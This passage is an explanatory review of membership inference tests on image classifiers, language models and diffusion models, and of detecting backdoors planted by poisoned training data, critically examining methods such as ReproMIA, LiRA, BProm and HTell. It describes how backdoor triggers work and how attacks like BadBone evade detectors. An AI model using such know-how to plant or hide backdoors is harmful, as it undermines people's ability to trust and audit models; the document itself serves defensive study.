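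This dependence is not the same as overfitting. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, measure overfitting by the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on test data, which is one number for the whole model. They define memorisation for a single record i:

mem(i) = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

The probabilities refer to repeated training runs, which differ because training is partly random. Suppose that 99 of 100 networks trained with an odd photograph of a cat label it correctly, but only 10 of 100 trained without it do. The photograph's memorisation score is the difference between the two rates, 0.89. An ordinary photograph that 98 of 100 networks label correctly without having seen it can score at most 0.02.

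If training and test data come from the same distribution, the expected accuracy gap is the average memorisation score, because a record left out of training is equivalent to a new record (apart from the tiny effect of training on one record fewer). The gap can be small even when a network strongly memorises some images. If it memorises 500 of its 50,000 training images with a score of 0.9 and none of the others, the gap is only 0.9 percentage points.

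### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. To measure the true-positive rate (TPR) at a 1% false-positive rate, the auditor sets the threshold so that the test wrongly flags 10 non-members, then counts the members it flags. If it flags 300, the TPR is 30%. Random guessing would flag about 10 members.

The other common metric is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. With the million member–non-member pairs here, an AUC of 80% means that the member scores higher in 800,000 of them. Random guessing gives 50%.

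The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate matters more when an individual accusation has consequences. If only 1,000 of 100,000 candidate images are members, a test with a 30% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags 300 members and 990 non-members.

### Why ordinary outputs give weak tests

The simplest test flags a record as a training member if the model's loss on it is low. Huang and colleagues applied it to a network that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly and 77.8% of the test images. The AUC was 78.8%, but at a 1% false positive rate the test found only 1.6% of the members. The network also has very low loss on many easy images it wasn't trained on, so these rank near the top along with the members.

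Watson and Guo (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, identify this as a main cause of false positives. To correct for it, they compare the model's score with that of a reference model that wasn't trained on the record. Suppose a plain photograph of an aeroplane has a loss of 0.02 and an odd photograph of a cat has a loss of 0.30. The loss test ranks the aeroplane as more likely to be a member. If the reference model's losses are 0.02 and 3.00, the comparison ranks the cat as more likely, because its loss is 2.70 lower than the reference model's.

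The likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, does this more precisely with many shadow models. Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, describe a version that uses only models trained without the record. It converts the probability p of the correct class into

s = log( p / (1 − p) )

and fits a bell curve to the shadow models' values of s for that record. If p is 0.99 on the model under study, s is 4.6. If the shadow models average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 1.2, the observed value is three standard deviations above their average. A model that hadn't seen the record would score that high only about 0.14% of the time.

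Calibration makes a large difference when memorisation is strong. Rita and colleagues inserted deliberately mislabelled CIFAR-10 images into training and tried to detect them at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A test that used only one model's loss found 23.4% of them, and LiRA found 97.0%. Ordinary images are much harder to detect because a network can often label them correctly without memorising them.

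LiRA needs many shadow models, up to 256 in the original work. Rita and colleagues avoid training any by querying the model on images similar to the one in question. This method found 85.0% of the mislabelled images, although the best version also needs a copy of the model saved early in training.

Another option is to change the query. In *Canary in a Coalmine*, Wen, Bansal and colleagues (2022) learn a small perturbation for each image that makes models confident if they were trained on the image and unconfident if they weren't. They use the same shadow models as LiRA, so the results can be compared directly with those from unperturbed queries. On CIFAR-10, TPR at 1% false positives rose from 17.8% to 22.0%, and AUC from 74.4% to 76.3%.

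The team's early attempts overfitted because a CIFAR-10 perturbation has 3,072 values, far more than the number of shadow models it has to separate. They easily found perturbations that separated those models perfectly but gave random results on others. The perturbations worked on unseen models once the team started from the original image and limited the size of the change.

### One pattern for all members

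ReproMIA learns one pattern for all records. Its general objective is

δ* = the δ in Ω that maximises E[ φ( g(M(x ⊕ δ)) − g(M(z ⊕ δ)) ) ]

Here x is a member, z is a non-member, and M is the model, whose weights stay fixed. The symbol ⊕ means applying the pattern δ, which for images is simple addition, and Ω is the set of allowed patterns. The function g turns the model's output into a membership score, and φ is any smooth function that increases with the difference between the two scores. E is the average over members and non-members. Training therefore optimizes δ to raise members' scores as far as possible above those of non-members, on average.

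This requires examples whose membership is known, which a model's owner has but an outsider usually doesn't. For image classifiers, Huang and colleagues train a shadow model on images they choose, so they know its members and non-members. By default, the shadow model has the same architecture as the target model (the one under study). They also train a reference model on separate images. The procedure has three steps.

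First, they learn the pattern on the shadow model by minimising

L = L_preserve + α · softplus( γ − (S̄_member − S̄_non-member) ) + β‖δ‖²

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on members, which keeps the pattern from making them unrecognisable. The second term is small when the average member score S̄ exceeds the average non-member score by more than a margin γ. Softplus, log(1 + eᵘ), is a smoothed version of max(0, u). The last term discourages large pattern values.

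The score S uses the log-probability of the correct class, s, and a calibrated version:

s_cal = ( s_model − s_reference ) · NI

Both models receive the image with the pattern on it. NI is a factor that depends on the image's neighbours in the data. It comes from *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks* (Shi, Ouyang and Wang, 2024), whose method, LDC-MIA, uses it to lower the scores of non-members that simple calibration would mistake for members.

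Second, Huang and colleagues train a small neural network to predict membership from s, s_cal and the image's label. Third, they add the finished pattern to each image they want to test, query the target model and the reference model, and pass the results to the small network. This step needs the target model's class probabilities but not its weights.

### Results on image classifiers

Huang and colleagues tested seven combinations of dataset and network. All seven networks classified at least 99.98% of their training images correctly. The table gives their test accuracy and the results of three membership tests, in percent:

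| Dataset and network | Test accuracy | AUC, loss | AUC, LDC-MIA | AUC, ReproMIA | TPR at 1%, loss | TPR at 1%, LDC-MIA | TPR at 1%, ReproMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 77.8 | 78.8 | 80.5 | 81.3 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 9.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 69.1 | 72.4 | 77.2 | 77.9 | 1.5 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 41.9 | 95.2 | 97.3 | 97.8 | 2.6 | 45.5 | 48.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 36.8 | 97.9 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 6.6 | 68.5 | 70.4 |
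| CINIC-10, VGG-16 | 57.8 | 78.8 | 84.3 | 85.1 | 1.9 | 9.3 | 10.6 |
| STL-10, WideResNet | 59.4 | 92.8 | 93.9 | 94.6 | 5.0 | 26.6 | 31.7 |
| ImageNet-100, WideResNet | 64.9 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.0 | 0.8 | 12.6 | 14.0 |
| Average | 58.2 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 2.8 | 25.4 | 27.4 |

ReproMIA beat LDC-MIA by 0.54 points of AUC and 1.96 points of TPR on average. The TPR gain means finding 274 of 1,000 members instead of 254, with 10 false alarms. More than a third of that gain came from STL-10. At the stricter limit of 0.1% false positives, the average TPR gain was 0.85 points, and ReproMIA did slightly worse than LDC-MIA on STL-10.

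Huang and colleagues didn't run the image-classifier test with the pattern set to zero and everything else unchanged, so they didn't isolate the pattern's contribution. The closest substitute is LDC-MIA, which uses the same neighbourhood-scaled calibration without a pattern but also has a different final classifier. The pattern therefore probably adds at most about half a point of AUC and two points of TPR. Almost all of the improvement over the loss test comes from calibration and from the small network that takes the scores as input.

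The comparison also leaves out the strongest competitor, LiRA, which Huang and colleagues list as a baseline but give no results for in their tables. Wen and colleagues measured 17.8% for LiRA on CIFAR-10, about twice ReproMIA's 9.2%, even though the AUC in their experiment was lower. The networks differed, so this doesn't show that LiRA would have won, but it makes the claim that ReproMIA is the best available method hard to accept for image classifiers.

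These networks also overfit so badly that their owner could notice without a pattern. Guessing that an image is a member whenever the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 classifies it correctly would be right for all the members and for the 63.2% of non-members that the network misclassifies, or 81.6% overall. The results don't show whether a pattern helps with a classifier that generalises well, where the signal is weaker and the owner would learn more from an audit.

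### Language models and image generators

Huang and colleagues report larger gains on other kinds of models. For a language model, the pattern is a sequence of learned vectors placed before the text, and the score depends on the words to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities. Huang and colleagues describe their setting as black-box, but the vectors have to be fed directly into the model, which a service that accepts only text wouldn't allow.

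On WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia texts, ReproMIA beat the runner-up by an average of 5.25 points of AUC and 10.68 points of true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, this means ranking the member above the non-member in 52,500 more of the million possible pairs, and finding about 275 members instead of 168 with the same 10 false alarms.

The WikiMIA gains may not reflect memorisation alone. WikiMIA decides membership by date, so members are older texts and non-members are newer ones. A pattern trained on labelled examples could learn to recognise newer topics instead of unseen text. The MIMIR benchmark avoids much of this problem by drawing members and non-members from the same sources. ReproMIA's average AUC across MIMIR's seven sources was only 0.7 to 0.8 points higher than that of the best earlier method on models with at least 1.4 billion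 parameters.

The number of learned vectors also affected the WikiMIA results. On Pythia-6.9B, AUC varied between 76.8% and 97.0% as the number rose from 10 to 120. The headline results use 70 vectors for one model, 80 for two and 100 for a fourth. If Huang and colleagues chose these numbers by looking at the test results, the reported gains are too high.

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. For these models, the pattern is again an array of pixel values, and the score measures how much the model's noise prediction changes between two stages of the process. On Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, ReproMIA beat the runner-up by an average of 3.70 points of AUC and 12.40 points of TPR. In the example with 1,000 members, ReproMIA would find 310 and the runner-up 186.

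Huang and colleagues also tested smaller diffusion models on three datasets and gained 4.07 points of AUC and 5.40 of TPR. They used a different limit on the pattern's size for each dataset, and each limit gave the best or nearly the best score. With a single limit for all three, the TPR gain would have been at most 3.0 points.

### Are training examples more or less sensitive?

Huang and colleagues explain the method in terms of the shape of the loss around each record. In their overview, they write that members lie in flatter regions, "making them more sensitive to reprogramming", and produce larger gradients early in training. In their detailed analysis, they argue the opposite on both points.

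For a small pattern δ, the loss changes according to

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where ∇L is the input gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves. When the model is almost certain of the right answer, as it is for most members, both the gradient and the curvature are close to zero. The pattern then changes the loss very little, so flatness makes members less sensitive.

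For example, take a network with two classes and write m for the margin, the correct class's logit minus the other one. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Suppose that a pattern lowers the margin by 2 for both a member and a non-member:

| | Margin before | Loss before | Slope of loss before | Margin after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 6 | 0.002 | −0.002 | 4 | 0.018 |
| Non-member | 1 | 0.313 | −0.269 | −1 | 1.313 |

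The non-member's loss rises by 1.0 and the member's by less than 0.02. The non-member's slope is more than 100 times as steep, so non-members contribute most of the gradient when training starts. Huang and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their appendix, but one of their assumptions already limits the members' contribution to a multiple of the small training loss.

The example also shows why a wider loss gap is poor evidence that the test improved. The gap grew from 0.31 to 1.30, but the pattern only subtracted the same amount from both margins. If it did this for every image, their ranking would stay the same, and so would AUC and TPR. This is also why a linear model can't be reprogrammed. Yet the separation term in ReproMIA's loss rewards a wider gap between average scores, whether or not the ranking improves.

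Huang and colleagues ran two direct checks. The first measured only the gap between the average losses of members and non-members, which the pattern widened on four language models. The second, on the language model LLaMA-30B, is more informative. The pattern made the members' scores cluster more tightly and the non-members' scores spread out, and the two groups overlapped less. This supports the view that non-members are more sensitive. Neither check measured gradients or curvature, and neither used an image classifier.

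Research on other tests supports the same conclusion. *MIST* (2023) describes one that predicts an image was in the training set when only a large change to the image alters the model's answer. Rita and colleagues found that slightly altered copies of a training image can receive nearly the same score as the image itself, so they had to use less similar images to imitate a model that hadn't been trained on it.

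Another test in *MIST* adds random noise to an image many times and predicts "member" if the loss rises in most cases. This is compatible with the previous point because a member's loss can rise more often than a non-member's and still rise by less. If a member's loss starts near zero, almost any change will raise it slightly, whereas a non-member's loss may move a long way up or down.

The flatness proof doesn't cover easy non-members, the new images that the model classifies confidently. It splits the curvature into one part that depends on how the logits respond to pixels and another that depends on the predicted probabilities p. The second part grows with 1 − Σp², which is 0.02 for probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and 0.48 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The proof uses the same bounds on the response to pixels for members and non-members, so the difference in curvature comes entirely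 from confidence. A new image that the model classifies with 99% confidence would look as flat as a member. The loss test fails because of these same images.

Huang and colleagues also argue from mutual information, which measures how much an output reduces uncertainty about membership. They prove that the pattern increases it, but only if the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves that all have the same width, with and without the pattern. Under that assumption, moving the averages further apart always increases mutual information. But a pattern that tripled both the distance between the averages and the width of the curves would add no information. The widths do change in the LLaMA-30B result, the only case Huang and colleagues plotted, so the proof doesn't cover it. The narrower member curve and smaller overlap in that plot support the claim better than the proof does.

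### Memorisation without a wide accuracy gap

If members and non-members come from the same distribution, a reliable membership signal shows that a model behaves differently on some records because it trained on them. It doesn't give the size of the accuracy gap. In Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the VGG-16 network has a wider gap than the WideResNet (31 points compared with 22) but a lower AUC. The signal can also appear without memorisation in Duddu and colleagues' sense, if training on a record makes a model more confident in a label it would have got right anyway.

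Duddu and colleagues built small artificial examples in which memorisation and overfitting occur separately. Adding noise to only the training records moved some of them close to the boundary between the classes, which produced memorisation without overfitting. Adding noise to only the test records produced overfitting without memorisation. Both cases depend on a systematic difference between the training and test data. They expect memorisation and overfitting to occur together in real applications.

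Khalil and colleagues looked for exposed examples in models that generalise well. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 in several ways and tested it with simple membership tests that use only the model's outputs:

| Training method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.97 | 87.91 | 60.27 |
| Label smoothing | 99.99 | 86.47 | 67.33 |
| Weight penalty and dropout | 99.85 | 91.78 | 56.00 |
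| Strong weight penalty | 60.35 | 59.71 | 50.06 |
| Differentially private training | 59.51 | 59.55 | 50.00 |

The third network was chosen as the example of a model that isn't overfitted, but the tests still did better than chance on it. Its gap is 8 points, so it is only less overfitted than the standard network, whose gap is 12 points. The tests detect almost nothing in the two networks without a gap, but those networks also misclassify 40% of the images.

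Khalil and colleagues examined the images that a loss test could identify as the third network's training data at a 1% false-positive rate. Most were outliers in their class, such as a cat behind a red net or a tiny bird in a large sky. A model can therefore treat typical images much the same whether or not it trained on them, while a few unusual training images can still be identified. So an AUC close to 50% doesn't show that all of a model's training images are safe from identification. Khalil and colleagues left a fuller evaluation at low false-positive rates to future work.

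Label smoothing, which trains a network to give slightly less certain answers, widened the gap by only 1.5 points but raised the AUC by 7. Huang and colleagues list it among the modern techniques that make members harder to detect, but in this experiment it made them easier to detect.

Differentially private training limits each record's influence by capping its contribution to the gradient and adding noise, so it should weaken a test for memorisation. When Huang and colleagues applied it to the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, ReproMIA's AUC fell from 81.3% to 53.5% at the strictest setting, so the signal seems to depend on what the network retained. The network's accuracy also fell, from 77.8% to 43.1%.

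### How well the shadow model has to match

For an outsider, the result also depends on how closely the shadow model resembles the target. A pattern learned on a badly overfitted shadow model is tuned to that model's extreme confidence on its training records. If the target had stronger regularisation, the pattern might detect little even if the target had memorised some unusual records. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern can transfer poorly when the data differ greatly. They mention trying shadow models with other architectures but don't report the scores, so their image results don't show how quickly the test degrades as the shadow model and target become less alike.

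A mismatch can also cause false accusations. The TPR at 1% false positives is measured at a threshold that wrongly flags exactly 1% of the target model's non-members. An outsider has to choose the threshold using the shadow model, and the same threshold could flag 5% of the target's non-members. The outsider could check this with images that certainly weren't in the training data, such as photographs taken after training ended, as long as they otherwise resemble the training images.

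The owner of a model can avoid most of these problems. They know which records are members, can set aside non-members from the same source, and can learn the pattern on the model itself. They should still hold out some members and non-members when training the pattern, because the pattern can also overfit the records it is trained on.

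## Using a learned pattern to detect backdoors

A learned pattern may also help show whether someone has tampered with a classifier. *Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that a classifier with a hidden backdoor is harder to reprogram for a new task than a clean one. Its detector, BProm, uses this difference to test a suspect model through queries alone.

### What a backdoor does

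A backdoored classifier behaves normally unless an image contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch or a faint overlay, in which case it gives the answer the attacker chose. Attackers usually plant the backdoor by tampering with some of the training data. In the most common kind, called all-to-one, every image with the trigger gets the same answer. Researchers call that answer the target class, but this section calls it the attacker's class to avoid confusion with the target task in reprogramming.

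Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the tampering. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a clean ResNet-18 classified 93.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and seven backdoored versions scored between 92.6% and 94.1%. The attack success rate, which is how often a model gives the attacker's answer when the trigger is present, was at least 98.7% for all seven.

Some defences look for triggers in each incoming image instead of checking the model. Huang and colleagues tested two of them, TeCo and SCALE-UP. On a backdoored network, they separated triggered images from ordinary ones with AUCs of 81% and 79%. On a clean network the AUCs were 45% and 51%, about the same as guessing. Triggers have no effect on a clean network, so screening its inputs has no benefit and can still reject ordinary images. Huang and colleagues conclude that a user should test the model first and screen its inputs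 only if it is backdoored.

### A class that borders on all the others

A classifier's last layers divide the space of internal features into regions, one for each class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) explains that a backdoor extends the region of the attacker's class in a new direction, which brings it closer to the other regions and creates a shortcut into it. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 detector, searches for such a shortcut by computing how large a change is needed to move images of the other classes into each class. It treats a class as suspicious if the change needed is unusually small.

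Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, write the condition for a network whose last layer is linear:

(w_t − w_j) · h + (w_t − w_j) · δ + (b_t − b_j) > Δ, for every other class j

Here h is the feature vector of an ordinary image, and δ is the shift the trigger causes in those features. The weights and bias of the attacker's class are w_t and b_t, those of class j are w_j and b_j, and Δ is a safety margin.

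Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 9 for "cat" and 2 for "truck", "truck" is the attacker's class, and the biases are equal. The first term is −7, so the trigger has to raise the truck score by more than 7 relative to the cat score. It also has to raise the truck score above the correct class's score for images of dogs, ships and every other class. Some direction in feature space must therefore lead from every class into "truck".

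A learned border might accidentally move the features of new images along this direction, and pictures from several classes of the new task could then all be classified as "truck". Huang and colleagues call the mismatch between the distorted regions and the classes of a clean dataset "class subspace inconsistency", and expect it to lower accuracy after reprogramming.

Their theoretical support for this is thin. They cite a theorem that the error on the target task is at most the error on the source task plus a term for how poorly the two sets of representations align, and argue that a backdoor increases this term. But raising the upper limit on the error doesn't force the error itself to rise. Training could also find a pattern that avoids the direction leading into the attacker's class. Experiments are needed to determine whether backdoored networks are harder to reprogram.

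### Reprogrammed accuracy and the size of the backdoor

Huang and colleagues planted backdoors in networks trained on CIFAR-10 or on GTSRB, a set of 43 kinds of traffic sign. They then reprogrammed the networks for STL-10, which has ten classes of photograph, so guessing would give 10%. One experiment varied the number of attacker's classes. Another varied the share of poisoned training images in an attack called Blend, which lays a faint image over the picture. These are the accuracies on STL-10 in percent:

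| Backdoor | Network trained on CIFAR-10 | Network trained on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker's class | 32.9 | 27.1 |
| Two attacker's classes | 24.3 | 19.9 |
| Three attacker's classes | 23.4 | 19.9 |
| Blend, 5% of images poisoned | 53.0 | 24.9 |
| Blend, 10% poisoned | 47.7 | 23.3 |
| Blend, 20% poisoned | 39.9 | 22.2 |

Accuracy falls as the backdoor gets stronger, as the theory predicts. However, Huang and colleagues don't report a clean network's accuracy for comparison, so we can't tell from these figures how far a backdoored network falls below a clean one.

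In this table, the source task also affects the score more than the backdoor does. The most lightly poisoned traffic-sign network scored 24.9%, well below the 39.9% of the most heavily poisoned CIFAR-10 network. This fits the earlier finding that a network's source training can make it resist reprogramming even without tampering. A fixed minimum score would therefore flag many clean models.

STL-10 is also a poor example of an unrelated task for a CIFAR-10 network, because the two datasets share nine of their ten classes. Huang and colleagues did not train an output mapping. If they paired the classes in their standard order, six of the ten (airplane, cat, deer, dog, ship and truck) were matched to themselves, which would have given a clean network a large advantage from the start. The backdoor may then have partly damaged the network's existing ability to recognise these classes, rather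 than its capacity to take on a new task.

### How BProm works

BProm compares the suspect model with shadow models like those used in the membership tests, except that some are known to be clean and others backdoored. The method requires a small set of clean images from the suspect's source task (Huang and colleagues used 1%, 5% or 10% of that task's test set) and a clean dataset for the new task, usually STL-10.

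1. **Train the shadow models.** The standard set has ten clean models with different starting weights and ten backdoored ones. All the backdoors are of one kind, BadNets, which uses a small patch as its trigger. Training took 4.8 hours for 20 ResNet-18 models.
2. **Learn a pattern for each shadow model.** The weights are available, so ordinary backpropagation works.
3. **Learn a pattern for the suspect.** Only queries are possible here, so BProm uses a search method called CMA-ES instead of the gradient estimates in BAR and BlackVIP. It draws a batch of candidate patterns from a bell curve, measures the loss for each one, shifts and reshapes the curve towards the best candidates, and repeats.
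4. **Record the responses.** BProm sends the same few test images from the new task through every reprogrammed shadow model and joins the returned probabilities into one row of numbers. With 50 images and a ten-class network, for example, each row would have 500 numbers.
5. **Train the second classifier.** This is a random forest, a collection of 10,000 decision trees that vote. It learns from the rows of the shadow models, labelled "clean" or "backdoored", and then classifies the suspect's row.

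The forest receives the full probabilities, not the reprogrammed accuracy, so it can use any difference between clean and backdoored models. Its success is therefore only indirect evidence for the theory about accuracy. Huang and colleagues also report a version with a single shadow model and no images from the source task. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged models that are backdoored with the share of backdoored models that are flagged, was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 on GTSRB. If half the models are backdoored, flagging every model gives an F1 of 0.67, so the simple version does better than that but is far from reliable.

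*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) describes an earlier detector, MNTD, which also trains a classifier on the responses of shadow models. It tunes a set of queries together with the classifier to make the responses as informative as possible, and doesn't use a new task. Huang and colleagues say MNTD needs 256 shadow models because it must be trained on many kinds of backdoor. On CIFAR-10, they report that MNTD has an AUC of 92% for BadNets and 95.5% for Blend, while BProm has 100% for both.

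BProm needs about 20 shadow models to detect backdoors well. In four tests with Blend and a variant of it, two shadow models gave AUCs between 66.7% and 96.7%, ten gave 85.4% to 98.9%, and 20 gave 100% in all four. Huang and colleagues didn't run the forest on responses to images with an untrained pattern, so it is unclear how much the reprogramming step adds to an ordinary comparison of outputs.

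### Scores against other defences

Huang and colleagues announce nine attacks, eight of which appear in their main comparison with ten other defences. Each test of BProm used 30 clean and 30 backdoored suspects, and the shadow models contained only BadNets backdoors. The table shows the average AUC over the eight attacks on ResNet-18, in percent:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| BProm, 10% of the test set | 100.0 | 98.3 |
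| Frequency | 96.3 | 95.0 |
| Activation clustering | 86.3 | 52.4 |
| Confusion training | 84.0 | 84.4 |
| MM-BD | 83.8 | 66.7 |
| SCAn | 82.2 | 82.9 |
| Spectral signatures | 74.7 | 69.2 |
| SentiNet | 71.6 | 77.6 |
| STRIP | 69.4 | 73.3 |
| SPECTRE | 67.9 | 64.0 |
| TED | 54.3 | 71.8 |

Most of these defences test individual images instead of whole models. STRIP examines incoming images, for example, and activation clustering looks for poisoned examples in the training data. Only MM-BD tests the whole model, and it needs the weights. An AUC for sorting images doesn't measure the same thing as an AUC for sorting models. The closest competitors are B3D and AEVA, which also test a whole model by queries, but Huang and colleagues discuss them without including them in the comparison.

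The averages for the other defences may also contain an error. Eight of the ten defences have the same scores, to the third decimal, for two attacks (BPP and WaNet) on both datasets, so one column is probably a copy of the other. Most of the copied scores are near 50%, so the mistake could make several competitors look worse than they were.

The tests are also small. Even if BProm raises no false alarms on 30 clean models, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10%. At that rate, most of the models it flags would be clean if backdoors are rare. The membership tests have the same problem when members are rare.

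### When the suspect differs from the shadow models

The suspect models were trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, while the shadow models were trained on only 100, or 1% of the test set. A network trained on ten images per class is a poor classifier, but Huang and colleagues report an AUC of 100% on CIFAR-10 for all seven attacks they tried with shadow models trained on this little data. They also got 100% on three attacks when the suspects were MobileNetV2 networks and the shadow models were ResNet-18s. Both are convolutional networks, so this is only a mild test of whether the method works across architectures.

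Other changes produced much weaker results:

| Test | Attack | AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB networks, reprogrammed for house numbers | WaNet | 50.0 |
| GTSRB networks, reprogrammed for house numbers | BadNets | 86.7 |
| CIFAR-10 networks, 5% of images poisoned | Blend | 60.7 |
| CIFAR-10 networks, 5% of images poisoned | Adap-Blend | 60.7 |
| Swin Transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | Dynamic | 80.0 |
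| Swin Transformers trained on GTSRB | Adap-Blend | 80.0 |
| ImageNet networks | Adap-Patch | 83.0 |

WaNet's trigger is a slight warping of the image, and Dynamic's trigger varies from image to image. The two "Adap" attacks were designed to avoid leaving an obvious trace in the network's features.

Huang and colleagues describe the results on house numbers as consistent with the others because the average is 90.0%, but that average includes a failure on WaNet. The WaNet scores (an AUC of 50% and an F1 of 0.667) fit a detector that called every model backdoored, including all 30 clean ones. The BadNets scores (an AUC of 86.7% and an F1 of 0.882) fit one that caught every backdoored model and wrongly flagged 8 of the 30 clean ones. The clean models don't depend on the attack, so the number of false alarms shouldn't change this much from one attack to the next. This change suggests that the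 verdict on a clean model can depend heavily on details of the run, such as which test images BProm draws.

The way BProm learns its patterns could cause such false alarms. It uses exact gradients to learn a pattern for each shadow model, but searches for one by querying the suspect model. If the search finds a worse pattern, a clean suspect will look harder to reprogram than the clean shadow models.

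The results for Blend on CIFAR-10 are also hard to reconcile. The AUC was 60.7% with 5% of the training images poisoned, 93.3% with 10%, and 100% with 20%. The theory predicts this rise, since weaker poisoning should distort the regions less. But in the main comparison, the AUC for Blend was 100% with only 0.3% of the images poisoned. Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Even more surprisingly, BProm detected backdoors that barely worked. With a 4 × 4 trigger, Adap-Blend succeeded on only 1.6% of the triggered CIFAR-10 images, yet BProm separated these networks from clean ones with an AUC of 100%. The backdoored networks' reprogrammed accuracy was 33.4%, close to the 31.3% of networks with a 16 × 16 trigger, whose backdoor worked 96.3% of the time. BProm must therefore respond to something other than a working shortcut into the attacker's class. It may detect traces of the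 poisoned training data, which would still be useful to know about. Or it may detect an unintended difference in how the clean and backdoored networks were trained, which wouldn't carry over to models from elsewhere.

The paper's text and tables give different average AUCs for the larger datasets. For ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the average is 89.9% in the text and 97.9% in the table. For ImageNet, it is 99.96% in the text and 95.7% in the table. The averages in the tables match the individual scores next to them.

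### Attacks that the test can miss

BProm is built for all-to-one backdoors, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it struggles with all-to-all ones. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger sends each class to a different wrong class, so the model might classify cats as dogs and dogs as ships, and no single class has to border on all the others. Huang and colleagues think the attacker has more control over the distortion in all-to-all attacks.

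Huang and colleagues also tested BProm on clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned training images keep their correct labels and may disturb the regions less. Its scores on two such attacks ranged from 0.78 to 1.00. They describe clean-label attacks and very light poisoning as candidates for adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to defeat a particular defence. They adjusted neither to BProm, though, because they did not know how an attacker could train a network to reduce the inconsistency directly.

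Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) later showed in *BadBone* that an attacker can avoid the loss of accuracy that BProm's theory relies on. Their tampered models kept good accuracy when reprogrammed, so good accuracy does not show that a model is free of backdoors. They found six defences, including MNTD, largely ineffective, but did not test BProm. Nobody outside Huang and colleagues' group appears to have published a replication of BProm.

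### Choosing better reference models

Much of the uncertainty arises because the shadow models differ so much from the suspect model. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by controlling the training task. In its scenario, a consumer protection authority pays a company to train a classifier on data the authority supplies, using a known recipe. The authority then trains fewer than 30 reference models on the same data, some clean and some poisoned. The clean ones differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training images, so they show how much models vary without poisoning.

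The authority doesn't reprogram anything. It measures how far the suspect's responses are from those of each clean reference model and takes the median distance as a score. It chooses the threshold that maximises

J = TPR + TNR − 1

on the reference models, where TPR is the share of poisoned models it flags and TNR is the share of clean models it passes. J is 1 for perfect separation and 0 for guessing.

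Berta and colleagues look for semantic backdoors, in which the trigger is a natural kind of image from outside the task rather than a mark added to an image. They found that their best version, which also asks the company to use adversarial training, often separated the clean and poisoned models completely. A buyer who downloads a finished model usually doesn't know what data it was trained on or how it was trained, so this procedure works only for someone who can commission the training.

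Yu and colleagues' detector, HTell, needs no reference models. It feeds random numbers into a network's last layers and checks whether the network predicts one class unusually often, as it should if a backdoor has enlarged that class's region. In tests on more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean models, HTell detected 99.03% of the backdoored ones with a false-alarm rate of 2.11%, taking about 13 milliseconds per check. This evidence is much broader than BProm's and supports the idea that backdoors often enlarge one region, but it doesn't show that the enlargement makes reprogramming harder.

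HTell needs direct access to a model's last layers, so it can't replace BProm for a hosted service that accepts only images. *DeBackdoor* (2025) describes a detector for such services that uses queries and a limited amount of data. It was tested on eight attacks, including all-to-all backdoors and backdoors that affect only one source class.

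## What a reprogrammed classifier inherits in robustness and privacy

A pattern leaves the frozen model's weights unchanged, so the reprogrammed model keeps whatever they acquired in source training, including any backdoors. It might also inherit resistance to adversarial examples, but most networks have none. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Endowing Visual Reprogramming with Adversarial Robustness*, attacked three ordinary ImageNet networks by changing each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range. The networks' accuracy fell from between 70% and 82% to zero.

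### Adversarial training and its cost in privacy

Adversarial training makes networks more resistant to such attacks. Its objective is

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of max ℓ( f(x + γ | θ), y ), where no entry of γ exceeds ε in size

Here γ is the attacker's change to the image and ε is its limit, usually 4/255 or 8/255. The maximum is too hard to compute exactly, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack takes several small steps that raise the loss, and after each step it returns any pixel value that has moved too far to within ε of the original. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it gets right after the attack.

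Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and it can also expose the training images. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, compared two CIFAR-10 networks. Their membership test checked whether the network's confidence in the correct class passed a threshold. Half of the images were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. These are the results in percent:

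| Network | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | Robust, training images | Robust, test images | Best membership test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
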